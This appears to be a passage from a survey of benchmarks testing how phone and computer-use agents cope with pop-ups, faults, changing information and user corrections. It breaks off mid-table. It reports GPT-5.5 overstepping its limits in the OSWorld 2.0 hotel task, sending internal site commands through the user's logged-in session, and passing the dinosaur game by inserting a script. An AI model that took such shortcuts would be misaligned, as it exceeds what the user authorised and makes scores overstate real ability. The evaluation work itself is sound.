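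Agents often got past a dialog by pressing Close. Chen and colleagues tested whether they could do more by making dialogs with only the harder option, such as "Install Now", so that the agent had to go through the installation and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL's RSR was 96.2% with two buttons and 41.3% with one, and AgentCPM's was 82.4% and 9.3%. These percentages can't be shares of the same number of tasks, so the two versions apparently covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a gap this large suggests that the agents had learned to skip interruptions and were poor at handling those they couldn't skip.

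In one run, GPT-4o detected that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. Its history still recorded the search term it had typed before the crash, but the search box now held a term suggested by the app. GPT-4o relied on the outdated history and pressed the search button without retyping its own term, and the task failed.

Without the button positions, Gemini's clean score fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, a larger drop than the interruptions caused. The interruptions then lowered its score by only 4.0 points instead of 11.8, probably because it was already failing many tasks by tapping in the wrong place.

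### Four faults and four responses in MobileBench-OL

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileBench-OL*, tested 12 agents on physical phones running popular Chinese apps with real accounts. This team, from the phone maker Xiaomi and two universities, is separate from the one behind RealGUINoise. Its noise test uses four faults, adapted from GUI-Robust, and each calls for a different response:

| Fault | What the test does | Right response | Result of a wrong response |
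|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | Carries out the agent's action twice | Go back | The agent continues from the wrong page |
| Unexecuted action | Blocks the action | Try again | The screen stays as it was |
| Delay | Shows a loading page while the app moves on behind it | Wait | The action lands on the hidden page |
| Pop-up | Shows a pop-up in place of the app | Close it | The pop-up stays, and the action has no effect |

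Going back is right if the second tap opened another page, but it won't undo a double tap on a Like button. The loading pages and pop-ups are images prepared in advance. Unlike AgentHijack's painted pop-ups, these pop-ups disappear when the agent taps the close button, so the test rewards the response that would work on a real phone.

The agents attempted the same 310 tasks with and without noise. These are the success rates of the six agents for which the paper also gives results by fault:

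| Agent | Clean | With noise | Repeated | Unexecuted | Delay | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% | 37.7% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.5% | 37.4% | 49.4% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 15.6% |
| M3A | 40.7% | 16.5% | 22.8% | 16.7% | 22.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
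| T3A | 21.6% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 5.2% |

The losses range from 2 tasks for Qwen2.5-VL to 75 for M3A. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 13 tasks, or 6.9% of its successes, while M3A lost 59.5% and T3A lost 73.1%. M3A and T3A choose targets from a numbered list of buttons and fields, as did the agents that lost most to visual noise in RealGUINoise. A mismatch between the list and the screen can't fully explain M3A's result, because M3A also did badly when the test only blocked an action, which leaves the list correct.

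With noise, M3A mostly got stuck, and the share of its runs that reached the step limit without meeting the task's conditions rose from 26.5% to 63.2%. The limit is three times the number of steps a person needs on a clean phone, and it stays the same when there is noise. All of Mobile-Agent-V2's failed runs, with or without noise, ended because it declared the task complete too early.

Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that pop-ups hurt performance most. The results clearly show this for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Mobile-Agent-V2 and M3A, but Qwen2.5-VL did worst with delays, and UI-TARS-7B did about as badly with unexecuted actions as with pop-ups. The percentages match separate groups of 76 to 79 tasks, so each task apparently had only one kind of fault. Without a fault-free score for each group, some of the difference between faults could come from differences between the tasks.

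The test may also understate the effect of noise. Each step has a 20% chance of a fault, so a six-step run has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of finishing without one. These undisturbed runs count towards the noisy score unless the testers repeated them.

### Newer agents without a clean comparison

The agents in D-GARA and MobileBench-OL use models from 2025 or earlier. Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer ones in *VenusBench-Mobile*. Part of their benchmark adds incoming calls, app crashes, failed operations and unrelated pop-ups to AndroidWorld tasks. There were evidently 16 of these tasks, since the scores are all multiples of one sixteenth.

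Gemini 3 Pro solved 12 of the 16 tasks and GPT-5.1 solved nine, each using a separate model, UI-Venus-72B, to find the targets on the screen. In a later conference talk, Gong and colleagues reported that Kimi K2.5 solved seven and Seed 2.0 solved five. The Wilson interval for Gemini's 75% success rate is about 51% to 90%, and GPT-5.1's interval overlaps most of it, so these results don't establish which of the two copes better.

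Gong and colleagues contrast Gemini's score with the one task that Qwen3-VL-8B solved, and say the gap separates robust agents from weak ones. But they don't report how the agents did on these 16 tasks without interruptions, so Qwen3-VL-8B may have failed because of the interruptions, or it may have been unable to do most of the tasks anyway. Gemini's 75% still shows that a newer agent can often finish a simple phone task despite an interruption. This was Gemini's best result in the benchmark's nine main categories. It scored 36.9% overall.

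A separate part of the benchmark repeats 20 tasks with one change at a time, using a Chinese instruction, a reworded instruction, a dark theme or a tablet layout. Gemini solved seven of the original tasks and between five and seven in each variation, but only three in all five settings. Gong and colleagues call this extreme brittleness. This is weak evidence, because an agent whose results vary from run to run would also solve fewer tasks in all five attempts than in a single attempt, even if nothing changed. GPT-5.1's fall from eight tasks to four on the tablet layout is more suggestive, though it also rests on very few tasks.

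### Interruptions and planted mistakes in AnTrap

*Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with newer models. Its benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 tasks, 116 from AndroidWorld and 120 new. It tests 16 models on each task without disturbances and with each of up to ten disturbances, which the paper calls traps. A trap has a 16% chance of firing at each step during the first 80% of the step budget. If no trap fires, the software restarts the run, so every scored trap run contains one. The agents also get 15% more steps to allow for recovery.

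AnTrap creates external interruptions with an app that displays permission requests, dialogs, notification banners and full-screen advertisements over whatever is open. The text can come from a bank of 92 ready-made texts, or the agent's own model can write it during the run, using the name of the open app. For a permission request, the model must supply a short title specific to the app, a reason for the request, and buttons to agree and refuse. A request for camera access then appears in an app that might need a camera, so the agent can't dismiss it just because it looks out of place.

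The model writes the pop-ups knowing the name of the app but not the user's task, so they are less closely tailored to the user's goal than the buttons that misled GPT-4o in Ma and colleagues' trial. The ready-made texts are better for comparing models, because when each model writes its own pop-ups, no two models face the same test.

Other traps imitate mistakes in the agent's own reasoning. In one, the model receives a screenshot from three steps earlier. In another, the software changes words on the screen, such as "Save" to "Delete". AnTrap then leaves the false screenshot out of the agent's history but keeps what the agent said and did in response. Suppose the agent booking Room 4 sees "Delete" where the Save button should be and notes that the form has no Save button. At the next step, the label is normal again and nothing in the history explains the mistaken note, so the agent has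 to notice that its earlier reasoning was wrong.

AnTrap also changes the agent's actions. It can move a tap by 20 to 50 pixels in each direction, turn a tap into a long press, press Cancel when the agent chose Confirm, or type the wrong text. The history still records the action the agent intended, so the agent can detect the error only from the next screenshot.

These traps test whether an agent can correct a mistake that appears to be its own. They go beyond ordinary interface noise. A slow phone might produce an outdated screenshot, but phones don't swap button labels or rewrite what an agent types. The table first lists the five disturbances a phone could plausibly produce, then the five that imitate the agent's mistakes. The scores are pass@3, so losses in single runs may be larger.

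| Disturbance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GUI-Owl-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 74.2% | 65.3% | 63.1% | 94.1% |
| External interruption | 64.8% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 94.1% |
| Blurred or blank area | 66.1% | 53.8% | 57.6% | 92.4% |
| Frozen phone | 63.1% | 50.0% | 42.4% | 93.2% |
| Jump to the home screen or recent apps | 63.1% | 52.5% | 26.3% | 92.8% |
| Unwanted presses of Back | 61.9% | 51.7% | 35.6% | – |
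| Outdated screenshot | 66.9% | 57.6% | 40.7% | – |
| False labels | 72.0% | 64.8% | 58.9% | – |
| Tap off target | 69.9% | – | 59.3% | 94.1% |
| Wrong type of touch | 67.8% | 61.9% | 55.5% | 93.6% |
| Wrong button or text | 69.5% | 61.9% | 57.2% | – |

The plausible phone faults lowered Claude's score by an average of 10.4 points, and the imitated mistakes lowered it by 5.0. The average drops were 12.7 and 3.8 points for GPT-5.4, and 22.1 and 8.8 for GUI-Owl-7B, a small open model. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 72.9% on clean runs, lost 9.3 points with each group. The paper's overall averages combine the two groups, so they understate the harm from plausible phone faults for the three models in the table.

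GUI-Owl-7B's score fell from 63.1% to 26.3% after a jump out of the app, a drop far too large to be chance. In one example, it was deleting several expenses when the jump occurred and then wrongly concluded that it had finished. People lost 1.3 points in the same test, since they only had to reopen the app. Differences of a point or two mean little, because one task is worth 0.4 points and a few models scored slightly higher with a trap than without.

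The frozen-phone test may be a little unfair. The phone doesn't respond to any command for up to a quarter of the original step budget, but the agent gets only 15% more steps to compensate. After one of the longest freezes, an agent that needed most of its steps could fail without making a mistake.

Models that reason at length before acting were no more robust. Across the ten traps, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost an average of 6.1 points, and the ordinary version lost 5.8. The reasoning version scored higher in both conditions, so reasoning helped with the tasks but did little to reduce the points lost to traps.

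### Training on the traps

Gan and colleagues also trained GUI-Owl-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B with the kind of reinforcement learning used for AgentHijack's remedy, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. They trained one version of each model on clean phones and ten others on one trap each, with 600 tasks that don't overlap with the test. These are GUI-Owl-7B's scores:

| Test condition | Before training | Trained clean | Trained on that trap | Trained on all ten traps |
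|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten) | 69.1% |
| External interruption | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% | 46.2% |
| Blurred or blank area | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% | 59.7% |
| Frozen phone | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Jump out of the app | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.1% |
| Unwanted presses of Back | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Clean training made the model better at the tasks but hardly helped with interruptions. It raised the model's score with pop-ups by 2.1 points, while training on pop-ups raised it by 11.0. In Zhou and colleagues' desktop experiments, by contrast, adding noise to the training made little difference with one method and seemed to hurt with another. Their noise included many kinds of event, whereas each of Gan and colleagues' specialist models was trained on a single trap. The same ready-made pop-ups also probably appeared in both training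 and testing for the specialist models, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with them.

The model trained on all ten traps did about as well as the one trained without any. Gan and colleagues suggest that it had too little training on each trap, which is plausible because it trained on the same number of tasks as each model that specialized in one trap. For now, the large gains require a separate model for each kind of interruption, and there is no way to tell in advance which kind will appear on a real phone.

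Practice did little to help agents, even the specialists, handle freezes, jumps and unwanted presses of Back. Gan and colleagues attribute this to agents relying too much on the current screen and too little on what happened earlier. A shortage of successful attempts to learn from is a less likely cause, at least for freezes, because GUI-Owl-7B handled freezes (42.4%) almost as well as pop-ups (43.2%) before training, yet practice added only 2.5 points for freezes.

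## New information and moving screens during a task

A message such as the facilities email about Room 4 changes what the agent should produce, so the agent has to find and fix the parts of its plan that are now wrong. It has plenty of time to do this because the email stays in the inbox.

A moving screen doesn't change the correct result, but it makes timing difficult. If the update notice over the booking form drifts across the display, the agent may fully understand the page and still miss the close button, which has moved by the time the agent clicks.

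### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, tests how agents handle new information and moving screens during a task. Its 108 tasks imitate whole pieces of work and take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email inbox, check them against bank records and copy the employee number from an earlier claim. One run took 493 steps across five applications. The benchmark runs its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so testers can send the agent a message partway through a run and inspect every site afterwards.

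Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints the agent passes, and a task counts as fully completed only if the agent passes all of them. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best within 500 steps, completing 20.6% of tasks with an average partial score of 54.8%. The tasks it didn't complete must therefore have averaged about 43%.

Partial scores can hide a missed message. If three of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints depend on a message that arrives late, an agent that never reads it can still score 89%. Full completion is a better measure of whether an agent kept up with new information, although an agent can also fail to complete the task for unrelated reasons.

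Later models complete about twice as many tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33% full completion and 77.67% partial on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39.25% and 69.56%. The 44.33% figure matches 43 tasks out of 97, so 11 of the 108 tasks may have gone unscored. Counting those 11 as failures would lower Opus 5's rate to 39.8%. Steel.dev records a Snorkel run of the same model at 31.43%, and warns that the benchmark's two releases differ in their tasks and grading. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but on an offline subset of the tasks.

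These totals are weak evidence of how the newer models handle messages or moving screens, because only ten tasks have changing information and six have moving screens, and at least one task has both.

### Chat messages that override earlier rules

In the purchase-order task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a form using rules that a manager has posted in a team chat. The rules cover budgets, permitted suppliers and a few exceptions. While the agent is reading the teams' requests, new messages arrive. One reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. A later one raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different hardware supplier. The agent then has to find every entry it decided under the old rules and decide it again.

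Chrome announces each message with a small notification in the corner of the screen that shows only the first few words. The notification looks much like the banners that an agent should dismiss in AnTrap. But the chat keeps every message, so an agent that missed all the notifications could still fill in the form correctly by rereading the channel just before finishing.

XLANG Lab's team found that once an agent had built an early decision into its plan, it often kept following the old rules, at least in part, after later messages changed them. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form's structure intact but missed a delayed approval for a software purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, picked up only some of the late corrections, and altered a row it was supposed to leave alone.

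GPT-5.5 failed in another way. It edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. An agent could make that mistake even if no message arrived, so a low score on this task doesn't by itself show that the agent overlooked an update.

### A pop-up that moves before the click lands

In the travel-booking task, the user wants a suite at a Paris hotel. The agent should open the booking page and select the room, and the user will enter the personal details. A promotional pop-up appears over the search results and keeps moving. In three successive screenshots, it is at the upper right, the lower left and the middle right. The agent reads the close button's position correctly each time, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

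A simple calculation shows how little time the agent has. If a button is w pixels wide and moves sideways at v pixels per second, a click aimed at its centre still hits it only if the delay d between screenshot and click satisfies:

> d < w / (2v)

If a 30-pixel button moves at 40 pixels per second, a click aimed at its center in the screenshot must land within 0.375 seconds to hit it. A model that reasons about the screenshot for several seconds will miss, and the longer it reasons, the further off the click will be. Faster models should do somewhat better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task in simulated OSWorld 2.0 runs, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the delay before each click can't be determined from these totals.

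Waiting doesn't help with a pop-up that never stops, whereas it can help with most of the timing noise in RealGUINoise, where information or controls arrive late. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and went on to the checkout. *OSWorld 2.0* describes some tasks of this kind as "structurally impossible" for agents that work from single screenshots, which is too strong for this task.

After repeated trouble with the pop-up, GPT-5.5 bypassed it. The agent read the website's code, found commands that the site uses internally, and called one to open the checkout with the right suite selected. It received full marks, but it had used the user's logged-in session to send commands that no button on the screen offered, which many users would not expect or want.

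### Whether the event caused the failure

Because scores can mislead in both directions, XLANG Lab's team also labelled what happened in each run by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3, judging each difficulty in a task separately. The label is "handled" if the agent met the difficulty and dealt with it, even by a workaround, as long as it fits the task. It is "blocked" if the agent met the difficulty and failed because of it, and "untested" if the agent never reached it, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it.

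Opus 4.7's run on the hotel task is labelled "handled" for the moving screen, regardless of what happened afterwards. MiniMax M3's purchase-order run is labelled "blocked" for changing information. GPT-5.5's run on Chrome's dinosaur game reached a passing score but is labelled "untested", because the agent inserted a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so it never had to play from screenshots.

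The scores below come from runs of up to 500 steps. Each cell gives full completions first and the average partial score second:

| Model | All 108 tasks | Changing information (10 tasks) | Moving screens (6 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9%, 49.1% | 3 tasks, 45.1% | 2 tasks, 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0%, 49.5% | 3 tasks, 46.2% | 3 tasks, 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3%, 41.5% | 1 task, 22.0% | 0 tasks, 4.7% |
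| MiniMax M3 | 4.6%, 22.3% | 0 tasks, 17.9% | 0 tasks, 6.4% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8%, 21.5% | 0 tasks, 16.3% | 0 tasks, 0.0% |

The XLANG Lab team lists changing information among the four areas where agents score lowest. These figures only partly support that. Sonnet 4.6's partial score was about half its overall average, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored only three or four points below their averages, and both fully completed these tasks at more than twice their overall rate. With only ten tasks, these estimates are imprecise. For three successes in ten tasks, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%.

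GPT-5.5's lead on moving screens is also doubtful. Two of its three full completions were apparently the hotel booking and the dinosaur game, and it bypassed the moving screen in both. The game is also a changing-information task, so one of its three successes in that group apparently also relied on a shortcut.

The labels handle such cases much better than the scores, but they still rest on someone's judgment of why a run failed. A paired version of the purchase-order task would give firmer evidence. In one run, the chat would contain the final rules from the start, and in the other, the rules would arrive in pieces as they do now. The correct form would be the same in both, so the original checker would still work. Any consistent difference between the runs would come from the updates arriving late.

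XLANG Lab's team also classified agents' activity in five-step stretches. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The team sees this as a clear opportunity for improvement, but the share alone is weak evidence, because an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair, and correcting a supplier's name may take one step out of 300. MiniMax M3 had the largest share and was one of the weakest models.

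GPT-5.5 also labelled the behaviour of four models from summaries of the same runs, and people verified the labels. For each model, the agent stopped with important work unfinished, or without properly checking the result, in 75% to 83% of runs. An agent that stops this early has no chance to discover that a message has made part of its work wrong.

### Silent changes in EnvOS

In *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a value that the agent has already seen changes without a notification, unlike the updates in the purchase-order task, which come with one. For example, a clinic session might move to another building after the agent reads its location but before the agent books it.

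A failure in such a test has several possible causes besides the agent. The change may have happened before the agent saw the old value, in which case nothing it knew was out of date. The updated page may never have reached the model, or the grader may be wrong. EnvOS tries to rule these out by defining each change as a combination of four parts:

> ρ = (δ, τ, c, g)

Here δ is the change to the application's records, τ is the event that triggers it, c determines how the agent can find out about it, and g ensures that it happens only once. In the clinic task, the trigger is armed once the website has sent the agent a page with the old location. The agent's next request to the booking form then changes the location in the database. The original page stays available and shows the new location if the agent reopens it.

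Before any model takes the test, scripts try each generated task. One script follows a correct route to confirm that the task is still possible after the change. Others are deliberately limited, such as by relying on the old value, to confirm that they fail. Further checks confirm that the change affects only the intended record, and that the grader rejects damaged records and accepts sound ones. A task is excluded if any check can't run.

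During a run, the software separately stores the pages the website sends and the images the model receives. Testers can use these records to confirm that the model received the old value before it changed, which they couldn't do with only a log of the change. They can't tell from the records whether the model noticed the value. If the model never received the information the test was meant to provide, the run is invalid and the testers can replace it. A valid run that uses up its allowed actions counts as a failure.

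Kadu and colleagues then varied what the agent saw just before its final decision. The record changed in every condition. In the clinic task, the confirmation page showed nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session's page, or the same reminder and link together with the current location. In the second task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the limit in the policy changed before it worked out the payment:

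> approved amount = min(claimed amount − deductible, current limit)

For a claim of $1,000 with a deductible of $100, an agent should approve $900 if the limit is $1,200, but only $700 if the limit has since dropped to $700. The approval page showed either nothing extra or the current policy, without the answer. Each model attempted the same set of tasks in every condition:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
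|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

In the clinic task, 13 bookings that had failed with the reminder succeeded when the location was shown, and none that had succeeded with the reminder failed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times, and the result remains significant after correction for all 12 tests in the paper. Sonnet 5's gain on insurance claims is significant alone but not after that correction, which the researchers chose only after seeing the insurance results. Gemini's result falls just short of significance, with five failures becoming successes and no successes becoming failures.

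The reminder's failure is the more worrying result. The reminder included a link and an instruction to check the session, but the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. Kadu and colleagues point out that the user's instructions didn't require this check. But following the link would have used very little of the 48-action limit, and a careful assistant would surely check the session before confirming an appointment.

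Opus 5 was much more careful with insurance claims. With nothing extra on the page, it looked up the policy again after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet 5 did so in one. Opus may have behaved so differently in the two tasks because of how the instructions were worded. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, which suggests that it could change, while the clinic instructions give no such hint. If so, a user could prevent many of these errors by telling the agent which facts to check last. A website could also prevent them by showing the current details on its confirmation page.

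The record changed on both sides of these comparisons, so they measure the benefit of showing the new value, not the harm done by the change. A few control runs changed an unrelated record instead. Opus 5 passed all three of these in the clinic task, but they used the page that displays the current location, so they can't serve as clean runs of the 0-of-16 condition. Some of the model's errors may come from the test software, which gives it only a short memo, a list of recent actions at each step, and a simplified browser.

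Kadu and colleagues also tested their grading by tampering with stored runs, such as by changing the recorded order of events. In the hardest of these tests, another AI agent created the cases. EnvOS caught 25 of 39 damaged records, compared with four for a simple check of the logs, but it accepted 12 as sound and rejected three of 16 undamaged ones. The researchers dispute 19 of the expected verdicts, but even automatic checks this extensive evidently miss some errors. The main results have some further support, since a separately written scorer agreed with the original on every outcome it could reconstruct.

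### Information that vanishes between screenshots

An agent can reread the chat or reopen the clinic's page to find what it missed, but some information appears on screen only briefly and is gone by the next screenshot. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built DynamicGUIBench to test agents on this problem, with 149 tasks based on OSWorld's software. In one example, a website briefly displays a cache error message telling the user to click Refresh. An agent that sees only the screens before and after the message keeps clicking Login.

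Other tasks depend on a recent selection or setting, a list whose order changes, or something shown in a video. The category that needs recent history seems to contain more than half of the tasks, and it partly tests memory as well as sight.

Of the existing agents, Qwen3-VL-8B did best, completing 15.1% of tasks within 50 steps. OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 8.1%. On ordinary OSWorld tasks, the same three scored 25.8%, 17.2% and 27.2%, respectively. UI-TARS scored highest of the three on OSWorld but lowest on DynamicGUIBench, which suggests that DynamicGUIBench measures something OSWorld doesn't. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, and without a version in which the brief messages stay on the screen, the results don't show how much of the drop is due to information disappearing.

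Liu and colleagues also built an agent, DynamicUI, that receives a recording of the screen. Software groups similar frames, describes one from each group, and passes on those that seem relevant to the task. A second model reviews the agent's progress and advises it, and a third component corrects the agent's notes when an action didn't do what the agent intended. With Qwen3-VL-8B making the decisions, the score rose to 22.1%:

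| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 15.1% |
| With selected frames from the recording | 17.4% |
| With selected frames and advice | 20.8% |
| With all three components | 22.1% |

The recording added only 2.3 points, or three or four tasks. The adviser, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed more. When Qwen3-VL-8B acted as its own adviser, the complete system scored 11.3%, lower than Qwen3-VL-8B with no help. Seeing what happens between screenshots therefore seems useful, but most of DynamicUI's advantage depends on a second, more reliable model. A recording alone also can't solve the moving pop-up, because the agent still has to decide and click before the button moves.

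### Training agents to adapt

Training agents to handle changing conditions requires many tasks in which something changes, each with a checker that tests for the new correct result. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates such tasks automatically from existing ones. Its agents call software tools directly instead of operating a screen, so the work is relevant to handling new information but not to clicking targets that move on screen.

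A language model proposes events that could plausibly affect a task, such as another guest taking the last hotel room. Some events come with a notice, some reveal only part of the change, and others come with no notice. The checker changes only where an event that actually occurred affects the correct result. For example, if a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the checker requires the new time and its other requirements stay the same. If the room becomes unavailable, the checker still requires the original time because the user hasn't agreed to another. The strictest check of a new task confirms that the checker rejects a solution to the original version and accepts an adapted one.

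The researchers trained three small Qwen3.5 models on 2,095 successful runs by a larger one. On CostBench, a travel-planning test in which prices and available tools change, the smallest model's completion rate rose from 3.0% to 70.3%. Much of that gain probably came from learning to use tools at all, since its rate of invalid tool calls fell from 19.8% to 0.2%. On the part of the Gaia2 benchmark that tests adaptability, two of the three models stayed at zero and the largest reached 2.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 55.0% there without this training.

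The experiment did not include a model trained on the same tasks without the changes, so it cannot directly separate the effect of practice at adapting from that of practice at the tasks. The best substitute is a comparison in which the researchers left out one type of event but kept the number of training runs at 1,048. When the middle-sized model was trained without events that change the environment, such as a tool becoming unavailable, it succeeded on 19.1% of tasks with faulty tools, compared with 24.1% after training on all types of event. Its success rates without faults were similar, at 61.0% and 61.8% respectively. This suggests that practice with such changes teaches the model some ability to recover, although the two training sets also covered somewhat different tasks.

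## Users who change a request while the agent is working

A user interruption such as "Sorry, make it Friday" goes straight to the agent, unlike the email about Room 4. The agent then has to correct anything it has already done under the old request. Such messages are an ordinary part of use. *OpenGCUA* (2026), a project on computer-use agents for people's own devices, notes that users may clarify or correct a request, or add constraints, while the agent works.

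The software around the model determines when the model receives the message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the design of such software, lists three options: hold the message until the agent finishes its current work, pass it on at the next step, or refuse it because the work is about to end, so the user must resend it. With the first option, the agent books the room for Thursday before it learns about Friday. In the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, a steering message reaches the agent once its running commands finish, and the agent carries on. A strict interruption instead discards the rest of the agent's current turn.

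### How InterruptBench writes and delivers its messages

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built InterruptBench to test messages of the steering kind. They started with the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a human-checked subset of WebArena that covers a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's management pages and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original request as a flawed first request and a later message that puts it right. The message can be an addition, a revision or a retraction. If the original task were to book Room 4 for the budget meeting on Thursday, the three versions might look like this:

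| Type | First request | Message during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Book a room for the budget meeting on Thursday | It has to be Room 4 |
| Revision | Book Room 6 for the budget meeting on Thursday | Sorry, I meant Room 4 |
| Retraction | Book Room 4 for the budget meeting on Thursday and order coffee | Leave out the coffee |

The model had to follow three rules. The first request and the message together must mean the same as the original request and lead to the same correct answer, so that WebArena-Lite's checker still works. The message must change the correct answer to the first request. It must sound like something a real user would write. The researchers then reviewed all the messages by hand.

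These rules exclude interruptions in which the request stays the same. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the original request word for word. The agent had to drop its own mistaken plan, and InterruptBench doesn't test whether agents can do that.

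The test delivers each message in three steps:

1. The agent works on the first request to the end without the message, and the researchers record how many actions it takes.
2. The software replays the first 60% of those actions.
3. The message arrives, and the agent continues from there with the web page and its history intact.

If the first run took ten actions, the message arrives after the sixth. The first run also serves as the baseline, with its result scored against the final goal. This is a good pairing because the two runs are identical until the message arrives, so random variation can make them differ only after that point.

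Zou and colleagues measure how quickly agents succeed after the message with a budget-limited success rate:

> SR(k) = (1/N) Σ I[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of runs, and τᵢ is the number of actions that run i takes between the message and success. I is 1 if τᵢ is at most k and 0 otherwise, so a run that never succeeds counts as 0. If three of four runs succeed after 2, 6 and 12 actions and the fourth fails, SR(5) is 25%, SR(10) is 50% and SR(30) is 75%. *AgentChangeBench*, a test of conversational agents that use software tools, has a related measure of how long an agent takes to recover when the user's goal shifts.

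### Success with and without the message

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91 of the 165 addition tasks (55%) with the message and 22 without it. It solved 21 tasks both ways, 70 only with the message, and one only without it. It failed the other 73 either way.

The table shows how many of the 165 tasks each model solved without the message and then with it:

| Model | Additions | Revisions | Retractions |
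|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 → 91 | 4 → 89 | 50 → 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 → 73 | 7 → 68 | 43 → 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 → 63 | 8 → 61 | 29 → 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 → 49 | 3 → 43 | 27 → 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 → 44 | 1 → 43 | 33 → 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 → 36 | 4 → 29 | 21 → 32 |

The success curves in the paper's main text show that the messages helped. Some captions in the appendix swap the labels for the two conditions, which would make the messages look harmful.

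The gains differ greatly between types, mostly because the totals without the message differ. With the message, Opus solved 91, 89 and 85 tasks, and the other models' totals are also fairly close across the three types. Since all three types end with the same 165 goals, agents seem to cope about equally well with each kind of change. Revisions show the largest gains because an agent that follows a wrong request almost never reaches the right answer by accident.

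Opus solved 50 of the retraction tasks without the message that retracts a constraint, although the second rule was meant to prevent this. An extra constraint doesn't always change the answer. If a user asks for the cheapest kettle under $40 and then drops the price limit, the answer is still the same kettle. The rule evidently failed for many tasks, and an agent can pass those tasks while ignoring the message.

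After the user's message, Mistral failed 10 of the 21 retraction tasks that it had solved without the message. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since the agent generates the last part of the run afresh. Replaying the first 60% of each run and letting the agent continue without a message would show how many outcomes change by chance.

### The Randyland route

In one map task, the agent reads a user's message but fails to act on it. The user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicks Go. The user then adds that the trip should start from Randyland, an art site elsewhere in the city.

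In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one, downtown, in the "From" field. It then reports the difference between the walking and driving times from downtown. In the successful run, it replaces the starting point, has the site recalculate the routes and reports the new difference.

Zou and colleagues class this message as an addition, but by the time it arrives the agent has already chosen the missing starting point itself, so the message has to work as a correction. The same would happen if a user asked for "a room", the agent reserved Room 6, and the user then said it had to be Room 4. How much an agent must undo depends on what it has already done, which can't be determined from the wording of the message.

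The failed run is also a clear case of stale state, because the agent's notes are current but it reads its answer from an outdated page. Checking the "From" field before answering would have caught the error. Zou and colleagues say that agents often continue with stale assumptions, but they don't count how many failures were of this kind.

### Whether agents build on their earlier work

The successful agent kept the directions page and the destination and changed one field. Another agent might have closed the map and started again. To distinguish the two, Zou and colleagues compare the actions in each interrupted run with those in its baseline, along with the output tokens, the small units of text that the model writes. These are the averages for additions:

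| Model | Actions, baseline | Actions, interrupted | Change in tokens |
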